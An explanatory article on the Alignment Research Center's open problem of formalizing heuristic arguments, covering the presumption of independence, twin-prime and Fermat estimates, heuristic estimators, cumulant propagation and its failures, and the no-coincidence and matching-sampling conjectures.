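# Formalizing the presumption of independence: ARC's open problem of heuristic arguments

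## What a heuristic argument is and what ARC asks for

A heuristic argument uses ordinary mathematical deduction except at certain steps, where the reasoner treats two quantities as unrelated because nobody has given a reason to think otherwise, so its conclusion is a best guess. Mathematicians and physicists reason this way all the time and mostly agree on which of these arguments are good, but no one has written down the rules. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that works on keeping advanced AI systems under their designers' control. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ARC researchers Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) posed the open problem of making heuristic arguments precise enough for a computer to evaluate.

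### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The number of such pairs up to a large number N depends on the probability that a random whole number between 1 and N and the number 2 above it are both prime. By the prime number theorem, each is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The theorem does not give the probability that both are prime, and nobody knows how to compute it.

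The presumption of independence fills the gap. When nothing is known about how X and Y are related, the default guess for the average of their product is the product of their averages: E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. For two events this means multiplying their probabilities, so

P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/ln²N,

which comes to N/ln²N pairs up to N. That number grows without limit. If one also treats the separate pairs as independent of each other, then infinitely many of them occur with probability 1, and this is the twin prime conjecture.

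The two events are related, though. A prime x bigger than 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd as well, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a random one. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect, making x + 2 less likely to be prime. Caldwell (2021), in *An Amazing Prime Heuristic*, accounts for all such effects by taking, for each prime p, the chance that p divides neither x nor x + 2, and dividing it by the chance that p divides neither of two unrelated numbers. For p = 2 that is 1/2 over 1/4, a factor of 2. For p = 3 it is 1/3 over 4/9, or 3/4, and for p = 5 it is 15/16. The factors then get closer to 1, and the product over all primes is about 1.32, so the revised estimate is 1.32·N/ln²N. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured a century ago that no further correction matters once N is large.

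There are 3,424,506 twin prime pairs up to one billion. The plain formula N/ln²N gives about 2.33 million, and multiplying by the factor of 1.32 raises this to 3,074,426. That is still 10 percent too low, mostly because the formula uses the density of primes near N for every number below N, and smaller numbers are more often prime. Caldwell lets the density vary by replacing N/ln²N with the integral of 1/ln²x from 2 to N. Without counting any pairs, this gives an estimate of 3,425,308, which is 802 too high.

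Progress towards a proof has been much slower. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. Other mathematicians had cut that bound to 246 by the next year, and it stayed there for twelve years. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 lowered it to 186, and within days *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), another GPT-6 manuscript, prompted by Romyar Sharifi, lowered it again. The twin prime conjecture requires a bound of 2. Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher behind the 186 result, said in an interview with a Chinese science newspaper, 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the conjecture is still far away, because the methods behind all these bounds hit a structural obstacle before they reach 2. The heuristic argument takes only a few lines because, as Christiano and colleagues explain, an estimate has to reflect only the correlations someone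 has noticed so far, while a proof has to rule out every other one.

### Estimates that later facts overturn

An estimate like this can be wrong in two ways, only one of which is visible in the numbers. The first is chance. The simple formula gives about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four (starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091), which is somewhat high but no reason to doubt the method.

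The same reasoning fails more seriously for pairs x and x + 1. Each number is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so there should be about N/ln²N pairs in which both are prime, and infinitely many with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. (Caldwell's recipe avoids this error because its factor for p = 2 is zero.) The probability of 1 accounted only for chance, not for the possibility that someone would notice a connection. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn it.

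Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, in positive whole numbers, contains a less obvious connection. For a given a, and b no bigger than a, the sum aⁿ + bⁿ lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range of aⁿ numbers. Exactly a of those numbers have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, and roughly a constant times a are perfect n-th powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for that a is a constant times 1/aⁿ⁻². Summed over all a, this grows quickly for n = 2, grows without limit but extremely slowly for n = 3, and converges to a small number for n = 4 and above. The heuristic therefore gives probability 1 that solutions exist for n = 2 and n = 3, a 2.8 percent chance for n = 4, and 0.14 percent for n = 5.

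For n = 3 this is wrong, because there are no solutions. A search up to a million gives only weak evidence of the error. The heuristic predicts about three solutions in that range, and the chance of finding none would be about 5 percent. A stronger reason to doubt the estimate is an algebraic identity that turns any solution for n = 3 into a new, larger one that is not just a multiple of the old. Christiano and colleagues note that, with more work, one can show that every large solution arises from smaller ones in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are therefore none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0.

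A heuristic that predicts sparse solutions can still be right. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ had no solutions, whereas the counting argument predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Expertise doesn't settle which guesses to believe either. Caldwell recounts that Hardy and Littlewood made two conjectures about primes that both looked sensible. The first was that any pattern of gaps that no small prime rules out occurs infinitely often. The second was that no later stretch of k consecutive numbers contains more primes than the numbers from 1 to k. In 1972 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that at least one of the two is false, and most mathematicians now suspect it is the second.

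### What ARC adds to the known heuristics

ARC acknowledges that this reasoning is old. Terence Tao stated it in general form in a 2012 blog post about the abc conjecture, another problem in number theory. His basic heuristic is that events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated should behave as if they were independent. His advanced heuristic is that events with some obvious correlation, and no further one that anybody suspects, should behave as if independent once one accounts for whatever causes the correlation. The factor of 1.32 comes from applying the advanced heuristic. Christiano and colleagues keep both rules but want to replace the words "obvious" and "suspects", which call for a judgement without giving a procedure for making it.

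The closest existing formalization is Harald Cramér's 1936 model, which replaces the primes with a random set that contains each number x with probability 1/ln x. If a statement holds for nearly all such sets, it is probably true of the primes. The model is of little help with questions outside number theory, such as whether the hash function SHA-256, which scrambles its input into 256 output bits, ever outputs all zeros on a 256-bit input. Treating the output bits as independent coin flips gives a probability of 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, that it does. Even within number theory, the model's estimate for twin primes omits the factor of 1.32.

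A natural way to correct the random model is to let anyone prove a property of the primes, then restrict the model to random sets with that property. Christiano and colleagues warn that this rule permits any conclusion. For example, the set of primes up to N certainly has this property: either it is exactly the set of primes up to N, or it contains no twin pair above 10. A random set is far more likely to satisfy this by having no such twins than by matching the primes exactly. Under the restricted model, then, there are almost certainly no twin primes above 10. A good formalization has to exclude this bad argument, even though it follows the rule and starts from a true fact, while keeping the factor of 1.32, which comes from a similar correction.

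### The heuristic estimator

ARC starts from proofs, which have long had a formal treatment. A proof checker is an efficient program that takes a statement and a candidate proof. It returns true or false if the proof is valid, and no verdict if the proof is invalid or missing. A heuristic estimator is also an efficient program, but it takes a quantity X and a set of heuristic arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a number, Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ), which is its best guess of X given those arguments. Even with no arguments, it must return a default estimate. The probability of a statement is the special case where X is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

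The estimator takes a set of arguments because no single argument is final. Suppose one argument shows that a circuit outputs 1 only when k apparently unrelated bits are all 1, each of which is 1 half the time. The estimate should then be 2⁻ᵏ. If another argument proves that two of those bits are almost always equal, the estimate should double. These two arguments are easy to merge, but others can be awkward. Another of ARC's examples is estimating the total weight of all closed routes that visit every point of a network once, where each link has a weight. An estimate based on the links leaving each point can differ even in sign from one based on the links arriving, and a good estimator has to combine the two. The paper finds a way to do this for that example but has no general method.

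What should such a program satisfy? Christiano and colleagues list six properties. In the table, Π stands for any collection of arguments already supplied.

| Property | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Constant expectations | Ẽ(c, Π) = c for any constant c |
| Linearity of expectation | Ẽ(aX + bY, Π) = a·Ẽ(X, Π) + b·Ẽ(Y, Π) |
| Respect for proofs | If π proves X ≥ 0, some argument π\* gives Ẽ(X, π\*, Π) ≥ 0 for every Π |
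| Independence of irrelevant arguments | Ẽ(X, π\*, Π) = Ẽ(X, Π) if π\* has no bearing on X |
| Invariance to repetition and rearrangement | Ẽ(X, Π) = Ẽ(X, Π′) if Π and Π′ contain the same arguments |
| Presumption of independence | Ẽ(XY, Π) = Ẽ(X, Π)·Ẽ(Y, Π) if nothing in Π gives a reason to think X and Y are related |

The estimate of a known number should be that number, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. Every provable statement should have a corresponding heuristic argument, and once the estimator has that argument, no other arguments should move the estimate past the proven bound. Irrelevant arguments, repeated arguments and the order of arguments should not affect the estimate. If no connection between two quantities is known, the estimate of their product should be the product of their estimates. The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence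 are informal, because "no bearing on" and "a reason to think" are close to the notions that need defining.

The conditions are hard to meet together, though each sounds harmless. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds on X and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds so far. Its estimates never contradict a proof, and they don't depend on the order or repetition of the proofs. Now let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so tangled that nobody can prove anything more about them. Whatever A and B are, exactly one of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so their sum is provably 1. But taking each product separately, we can prove only that it lies between 0 and 1, so the estimator gives each one 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, which violates linearity. A sensible estimator would give each product 1/4,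 as the presumption of independence does.

The 2022 paper reports that no known estimator has all six properties, including its own best attempt, cumulant propagation. The properties don't require every valid argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, which would be too strong a requirement. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 rightly moves the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who picks true facts selectively can therefore usually mislead even an ideal estimator, which makes it hard to define what resisting bad arguments should mean.

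### The acceptance test

Coherence is not enough anyway. The estimator should also accept the arguments that mathematicians find convincing, starting with the one for twin primes. Section 5 of the paper turns this into a test. Each test case has three parts: a quantity X, a value μ, and an informal argument that X is about μ. Someone translates the informal argument into a formal one, π, which may be laborious but should not take any new idea. The estimator passes if some such π exists with

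Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ for every set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ that contains π.

So the good argument has to keep the estimate from moving far, whatever an adversary adds. This test doesn't need a definition of "spurious", because it uses only cases where a big revision would astonish the experts. In those cases, any argument that moves the estimate far is probably a bad one. What counts as far depends on the case. For the chance that SHA-256 has an all-zero output, corrections of around 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, while a correction of 2⁻¹²⁸ would be major news in cryptography.

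The test's weakness is the choice of cases. Suppose someone had listed Fermat's equation for n = 3, with μ set to 1, before anyone knew the identity. An estimator that correctly accounted for the identity would have failed the test, and one that ignored it would have passed.

A fixed list of cases is also trivial to pass, because a programmer can write the expected answers into the estimator and have it ignore every argument. The test therefore needs held-out cases that are similar in kind but unknown to whoever designs the program, and ARC said it would keep a large private set. The paper also suggests requiring the estimator to be simple, which would rule out a long table of stored answers. There should be enough cases to draw on. The paper's three authors took a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find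 a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. Cramér's model would justify only about 30 percent. The authors admit that these figures rest on their own sense of what is convincing, but the figures suggest that most of the convincing arguments are ad hoc and not covered by any existing model.

### Deductive and inductive estimates

Sampling is a much easier way to estimate many quantities, but ARC wants something else. Suppose a circuit reads 20 bits and returns 0 or 1, and someone runs it on a hundred random inputs and gets 1 every time. For what fraction of all 1,048,576 possible inputs does it return 1?

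An inductive estimate assumes that the unchecked inputs resemble the checked ones. If the true fraction were below 97 percent, a run of a hundred 1s would have had less than a 5 percent chance, so the estimate is that nearly all inputs give 1. A deductive estimate doesn't assume this resemblance. If it starts with a default of 1/2 for each input, the hundred runs settle only those hundred inputs, and the estimate rises from 50 percent to 50.005 percent. Betting on that estimate would be foolish, but a deductive estimate can get close to 1 only when someone finds a reason in the circuit itself. For example, the output might be 1 whenever any of ten unrelated bits is 1, with each bit being 1 half the time. The estimate is then 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or 99.9 percent, and the circuit's structure explains why it is so high.

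ARC's treatment of Fermat's equation for n = 4 works the same way. About half a percentage point of the estimated 2.8 percent chance of a solution comes from a = 6. The only fourth power in the relevant range is 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power, so a = 6 yields no solution. The estimate therefore drops by that half point, to 2.3 percent. Ruling out a = 6 does not lower the estimated chance of a solution for any larger a.

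Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot precisely define the distinction between inductive and deductive arguments, but they can say what each is good for. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, which no computer will ever run, whereas an argument from a circuit's structure can sometimes distinguish them quickly. Earlier theories of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including logical induction, are mostly inductive. An inductive reasoner learns to predict the next case from previous ones. It might come to trust heuristic arguments after seeing them succeed often enough, but it would not be persuaded by the twin prime argument on first reading. Christiano and colleagues also conjecture that every true mathematical statement has a deductive argument for its plausibility, a forerunner of ARC's no-coincidence principle.

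ARC wants to explain the behavior of neural networks that are too large and irregular for proof to be feasible. In *ARC paper*, an outside summary, Jenner (2022) places heuristic arguments between formal verification, which demands certainty, and interpretability research, which looks for explanations that people can follow. A heuristic argument would only need to be checkable by a machine.

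## Building an estimator from means, covariances and cumulants, and where it breaks

ARC's attempt at an estimator works on circuits, where each value comes from earlier values by a simple rule. A Boolean circuit takes in bits and combines them two at a time, through gates such as AND and OR, until one output bit is left. The task is to estimate how often that bit is 1 when the inputs are random. Christiano and colleagues start with the crudest method, presuming independence at every gate. Each input is 1 with probability 1/2. If the bits entering a gate are 1 with probabilities p and q, the estimate for an AND gate is pq, and for an OR gate it is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

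"Formalizing the presumption of independence" gives an example circuit with three inputs. The last gate is an XOR of two AND gates, so it outputs 1 when exactly one of them does. The method gives each AND gate a 3/8 probability of outputting 1 and treats the two as independent, so its estimate for the XOR is (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, a little under one half. The circuit outputs 1 on only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true probability is 2/8. The estimate is too high because the AND gates share an input, which makes them agree more often than unrelated gates would, and the XOR outputs 0 whenever they agree. A better estimator has to keep some record of which values are related.

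### Means and covariances

The record is easier to keep in an arithmetic circuit, whose values are real numbers and whose gates only add or multiply. ARC assumes the inputs z₁, z₂, … are independent draws from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and asks for the average output.

Mean propagation is a crude method that adds means at a sum gate and multiplies them at a product gate. In (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so the estimate is 0. Multiplying out gives z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂², where the last term averages 1 and the others average 0, so the true mean is 1. The estimate is wrong because z₂ appears in both factors.

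Covariance propagation also stores a covariance for every pair of values, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. (The covariance of a value with itself is its variance.) Suppose a gate computes a new value from u and v, and t is any value computed earlier. The update rules are:

| | Sum, w = u + v | Product, w = uv |
|---|---|---|
| E[w] | E[u] + E[v] | E[u]E[v] + Cov(u, v) |
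| Cov(t, w) | Cov(t, u) + Cov(t, v) | Cov(t, u)E[v] + Cov(t, v)E[u] |
| Var(w) | Var(u) + Var(v) + 2Cov(u, v) | Var(u)Var(v) + Cov(u, v)² + Var(u)E[v]² + Var(v)E[u]² + 2Cov(u, v)E[u]E[v] |

In the example, z₂ has covariance 1 with itself. Adding the constant 1 or the unrelated z₁ doesn't change the covariance, so the two brackets also have covariance 1. The estimate for their product is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is correct.

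The rules for sums are exact, and so is the rule for the mean of a product. The other two product rules require a guess, because the covariance of t with uv depends on the joint distribution of all three values, which pairwise covariances don't determine. ARC assumes that the values are jointly Gaussian, meaning that together they follow a many-dimensional bell curve. This distribution has the most entropy of any with the given means and covariances, so in that sense it is the weakest assumption. There is also no obvious reason to expect the truth to deviate from it in one direction rather than another.

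The guess can still be far off. Let x = z², where z is a standard normal input. Covariance propagation correctly gives x a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, and x² a mean of 3. It then estimates the covariance of x² and x as 2 + 2 = 4, which makes its estimate for the mean of x³ 3 × 1 + 4 = 7. The true mean is 15, since x³ = z⁶. Christiano and colleagues report that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks. They could not turn this into a guarantee, because it is easy to build circuits on which the method does worse than no estimate.

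### Cumulants

The missing 8 in that example is a cumulant. Cumulants split the average of a product into contributions from every way of grouping the factors. For three variables,

E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + E[X]E[Y]E[Z].

The first cumulant κ(X) is the mean and the second, κ(X, Y), is the covariance. The third, κ(X, Y, Z), is what remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting the terms built from means and covariances. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern. The average of a product of n variables is a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into groups, where each term is the product of its groups' cumulants. For example, if X = Y = Z = z² and z is a standard normal variable, then E[XYZ] = 8 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 15.

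This lets ARC extend the presumption of independence beyond pairs. For two variables, the presumption sets an unknown κ(X, Y) to zero. For n variables, the default is no n-way interaction, so an unknown κ(X₁, …, Xₙ) is zero until someone gives a reason it shouldn't be. Covariance propagation already used this default for groups of three, because a Gaussian's cumulants above the second are zero. Cumulant propagation goes through the circuit gate by gate, computing cumulants up to a chosen order and setting the rest to zero. ARC found that higher orders kept improving the estimates but required more computation.

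The number of cumulants rises steeply with group size. A circuit with 1,000 values has about half a million pairs and over 40 billion groups of four. The sparse version of the estimator therefore tracks only some cumulants. An argument π is a list of groups whose cumulants should be tracked, and the estimator treats all other cumulants as zero. To combine several arguments, it merges their lists. According to ARC, this estimator satisfies all six properties except respect for proofs.

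### Negative squares

The failure shows up with three variables. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and let π track the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z, both 0.9, but not that of X with Z. Then

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z).

Setting the untracked covariance to zero gives an estimate of −1.2, but a square cannot be negative. Because X and Z both follow Y so closely, their covariance must be at least 0.62. The maximum-entropy guess for it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42.

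The same fault produces impossible probabilities when the estimator runs on a Boolean circuit rewritten as arithmetic. A bit b equals its own square, so a negative probability that b = 1 is a negative estimate of b², and a probability above 1 is a negative estimate of (1 − b)².

Tracking every covariance avoids the problem for covariances. That takes time proportional to the square of the circuit's size, which some readers may find acceptable. No comparable solution is known for higher cumulants. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0, while the sixth is untracked. Setting the sixth to zero gives E[X⁴] = 103 and E[X⁶] = 1,515, so the estimate of E[(100X − X³)²], which can't be negative, is 10,000 − 20,600 + 1,515 = −9,085. (The paper gives −8,485 because it uses 100 for E[X⁴].) To be consistent with the other figures, the sixth cumulant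 must be at least 9,094. Maximum entropy doesn't supply a value this time, because a distribution can meet the constraints by being almost exactly Gaussian and taking an enormous value with tiny probability. As that value gets rarer and larger, the entropy rises and the sixth cumulant grows without limit.

Christiano and colleagues reject the obvious fix, which is to return 0 whenever someone proves that a quantity is a sum of squares and the estimate is negative. This breaks linearity, discards everything that went into the estimate, and amounts to guessing that the untracked terms exactly cancel the tracked ones. They also object to ignoring the covariances that cause trouble. If A, B, C and D have mean 0, and Cov(A, B) and Cov(C, D) are both 1, those covariances are a good first reason to expect ABCD to average about 1. An estimator that is allowed to ignore this reason could end up having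 to ignore nearly all reasons.

### What an efficient estimator can guarantee

An estimator can respect proofs if we give up some other property. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) constructs an efficient estimator for Boolean circuits that has both linearity and respect for proofs. Linearity here means that the estimate for a circuit is the average of the estimates with one input fixed at 0 and at 1. The estimator collects every proven linear inequality between the circuits' probabilities, adds the equations that linearity requires, and finds estimates that satisfy them all.

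Usually many sets of numbers satisfy the constraints, and the program's choice among them is arbitrary. Neyman considers taking the centre of the allowed region instead. For three circuits about which nothing is known, this gives each a probability of 1/2, as it should. Suppose we then add the inequalities that relate the three to a fourth circuit, which outputs 1 when all three do. These inequalities hold for any three circuits, so they contain no information about these particular ones. Yet adding them moves the estimate for each of the three from 1/2 to 14/25. This change violates another of the six properties, that an irrelevant argument should not affect the estimate.

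Ideally, every estimated probability would lie between 0 and 1 without anyone having to supply a proof for each circuit. Neyman also proves that no efficient estimator can have this property together with linearity and respect for proofs, unless counting the solutions of a logical formula is easy, which complexity theorists do not believe.

The proof uses formulas made of k clauses, where each clause fails for exactly one setting of its three variables. Neyman combines all the formulas that differ only in which variables they negate into a single circuit, with extra inputs that select the formula. A short proof shows that the circuit's average output over all inputs is (7/8)ᵏ, and 8k other short proofs show that the output is 0 whenever a given clause fails in a given way. Given all these proofs, the estimator must assign an average of 0 to the inputs that break a clause, and since no estimate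 may be negative, each of these must be 0. No estimate on the remaining inputs may exceed 1, so all of them must equal 1 for the overall average to be (7/8)ᵏ. The estimates are therefore exactly right on every input, and by linearity the estimate for any single formula is the exact fraction of settings that satisfy it, which gives the number of solutions.

This does not rule out the six properties, because they require sensible bounds only after someone has supplied the relevant proof. But an efficient estimator with linearity and respect for proofs will sometimes give an impossible probability by default. The fault in cumulant propagation is therefore that pointing out a negative estimate for a square leads to no good correction, rather than that such estimates occur at all.

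### True arguments, selected to mislead

If a proof that A = 1 moves the estimate of A + B + C away from its true value of −1, that could be bad luck, but an adversary can cause a much larger error by choosing what to reveal. Suppose a sum has 10,000 unknown terms, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The total will typically be within a hundred or two of zero, but an adversary who reveals only the positive terms can raise the estimate to about 5,000 without stating anything false.

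In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues show that for some infinite sums, no number of arguments fixes this. One example is the sum of f(x)/xˢ over all positive whole numbers x, where each f(x) is +1 or −1 at random and s is between 1/2 and 1. The sum is almost certainly finite, but its positive terms alone add up to infinity and its negative terms alone to minus infinity. However many terms the estimator has been given, someone choosing which terms to give it next can push its estimate as high or as low as they like.

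Letting two opponents argue does not help. Suppose each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, and the two sides take turns revealing the earliest remaining term that favors them. The k-th positive term comes near x = 3k and adds 2/(3k)ˢ. The k-th negative term comes near x = 1.5k and subtracts 2ˢ/(3k)ˢ, which is less because s is below 1. Each exchange therefore raises the estimate, which goes to infinity while the true sum stays finite. Even a proven bound on the quantity isn't enough. ARC gives an example of a quantity between −1 and 1 whose estimate can swing between those two values forever.

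A careful person would consider who chose the arguments, and that an opponent with a stronger argument would have used it. A heuristic estimator receives only the arguments, so it cannot reason this way. ARC thinks this problem arises only for badly behaved quantities like these sums. If it arose for quantities in general, no estimator could pass the acceptance test, in which an adversary can add any arguments. ARC says this would put the whole project in doubt.

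### Merging arguments, and errors nobody can predict

Arguments chosen in good faith can also be hard to combine. ARC illustrates what combining them successfully takes with the problem of estimating the total weight of all closed routes through a network, where a route's weight is the product of the weights of its links. With n points, the crude estimate is the number of routes times the nth power of the average link weight. One argument improves on this by using a separate average for the links leaving each point, and another does so by using a separate average for the links arriving at each point.

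To merge the two arguments, ARC imagines drawing n links at random, with heavier links more likely. It then presumes that "exactly one link leaves each point" and "exactly one link arrives at each point" are independent events. This in effect applies both corrections to the crude estimate, so if one argument halves it and the other divides it by three, the merged estimate is a sixth of the crude one. Routes with negative weight need a separate calculation. The merged estimate worked well on many kinds of network, but it did worse than the crude estimate where a few links were very heavy. Drawing the same heavy link twice makes both events fail, so the events are correlated. Accounting for repeated draws usually made the merged estimate significantly better than either original estimate.

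People had to find each of those steps, but ARC wanted a general rule. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) looks for one in the principle of unpredictable errors, the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Consider the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digits are calculated, each is expected to average 4.5, so the estimate is 90. Calculating that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and after all twenty digits it reaches the true value, 78. But there should be no reason to expect this fall before calculating any digits, because any such reason should already have lowered the first estimate.

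The most direct formal version is iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any smaller set Π′ drawn from it,

Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′).

This means the current estimate is the best guess of what the estimate will be after more arguments. A second version, error orthogonality, also requires the error in estimating Y to be uncorrelated with the estimate of any other quantity X based on some or all of the same arguments. Otherwise, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

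Both conditions apply the estimator to its own output, which causes two problems. A programmer might satisfy iterated estimation by having the program recognize expressions of that form and return the required answer. The conditions also give little guidance on how to build an estimator, because even their simplest consequences involve the estimator's own code.

Christiano and colleagues therefore replaced the outer estimate with a true average over many similar problems. They call an estimator f accurate with respect to a predictor X if

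E[(Y − f(Y))·X] = 0,

where the average runs over a chosen distribution of expressions Y. Suppose Y is 2a + 3b, with a and b independent standard normal numbers, and f returns 3b. The estimate is right on average, but its error of 2a is correlated with a, so f is not accurate with respect to a. Adding 2a fixes it. Linear regression finds the best such additions for any list of predictors, and so looked like a general way to merge arguments.

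Merging arguments by regression failed on two test problems. The first was the average product of n jointly normal variables with mean 0. This equals a sum over all ways of pairing the variables, where each term multiplies the covariances of its pairs. With 20 variables there are 654,729,075 pairings. Each argument computes some structured part of the sum. Regression requires the correlation between two arguments, which depends on how many pairings they share. The paper proves that counting the shared pairings is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. So unless such counting is easy, some pairs of arguments have no efficient linear merger, even though each argument is quick to evaluate alone. The authors conjecture that more complicated accurate mergers can't be computed efficiently either. They found an efficient approximate method for arguments that do not overlap too strongly,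 and left the general case open.

The second problem was estimating the permanent of a square matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. Regression could merge three simple estimates into one that met the definition of accuracy, but the result was sometimes negative for matrices with only positive entries. A more natural way of combining the three never gives a negative estimate for such matrices, but it is not accurate under the definition. ARC therefore gave up on accuracy as a formal version of the principle. It kept the principle itself, without a formalization it was satisfied with, and turned to treating a heuristic argument as a model of how the values inside a neural network are distributed.

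## Testing an estimator against random sampling

In 2025 ARC settled on a more practical standard. Given a suitable explanation of how a system is built, an estimator should predict the system's average output at least as accurately as running the system on random inputs for the same computing time. This standard is demanding because sampling picks up every regularity in the outputs, whatever its cause. An estimator that relies on explanations can match sampling only if every such regularity has an explanation.

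### Coincidences and explanations

The no-coincidence principle is the belief that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. The Alignment Research Center connects it with the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who used this idea to explain why mathematicians sometimes believe statements that nobody has proved. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, but a lasting shortage of 7s would be too strange to have no explanation.

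ARC turned the principle into a precise conjecture in 2025, using reversible circuits, which scramble their input bits in a way that another circuit can undo. A circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits has about a million inputs whose last ten bits are all 0. If the circuit scrambles like a random function, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten 0s, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. If we find a circuit that gives none, we should suspect that its structure explains why.

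The conjecture covers circuits with 3n bits and endings of n zeros, for any n. Under the conjecture, some fast program takes a circuit and a proposed explanation π, then accepts or rejects. Every circuit with the property must have a reasonably short π that the program accepts. For 99 percent of random circuits, the program must reject every π. The second requirement is a form of soundness that allows spurious explanations for only a few circuits. If the program had to reject every π for every circuit without the property, an accepted π would prove that the circuit has the property. Complexity theorists doubt that every circuit with the property has a short proof.

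*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes the same conjecture with very wide random neural networks instead of reversible circuits, since networks are closer to what ARC cares about. The argument requires a network whose outputs are nearly independent when its weights are random. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson show that this happens exactly when the activation function (the fixed non-linear function inside the network) averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common choice ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, averages about 0.4, so it does not meet this condition. Even with a suitable function, making the dependence exponentially small may require an exponentially wide network. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

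### The matching sampling principle

Both conjectures concern extreme coincidences and require only a yes-or-no answer, whereas an estimator has to return a number and get small deviations right too. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, but a crude heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50 percent. Testing about 10,000 random inputs is enough to reveal the difference. How could an estimator find it without sampling?

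The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers two possibilities. In the first, several gates share inputs, and the estimator can correct for this if the explanation includes it. In the second, only the first ten input bits affect the output, and 49 percent of their 1,024 settings give a 1 purely by chance. There is no deeper reason for that figure, but if the explanation includes the fact that only ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the runs that sampling needs.

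With time for only 512 runs, the estimator would check half the settings and estimate 50 percent for the rest. Its squared error would typically be about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement. Because of cases like this, ARC asks only that an estimator match sampling in general. It expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure.

To state the principle, write M_θ(c, x) for the output of a network with architecture M and parameters θ, where x is a random input and c is a random "context". The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture M has an estimator G such that, for all parameters θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ, that makes the following true for every error tolerance ε > 0:

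1. G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), meaning at most a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two limits describe what sampling achieves. Averaging 1/ε² random runs takes 1/ε² times as long as one run, and the squared error of the average is ε² times the variance of a single output.

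ARC added the context c because its first version had only x, so π could contain the average output and G could just return it. In the repaired version, π must be fixed before c is drawn, and a table with an answer for every possible context would be too long. G only has to be accurate on average over c. Requiring accuracy for every c would be too much, because c could encode any program, and π cannot contain an explanation of a program chosen later.

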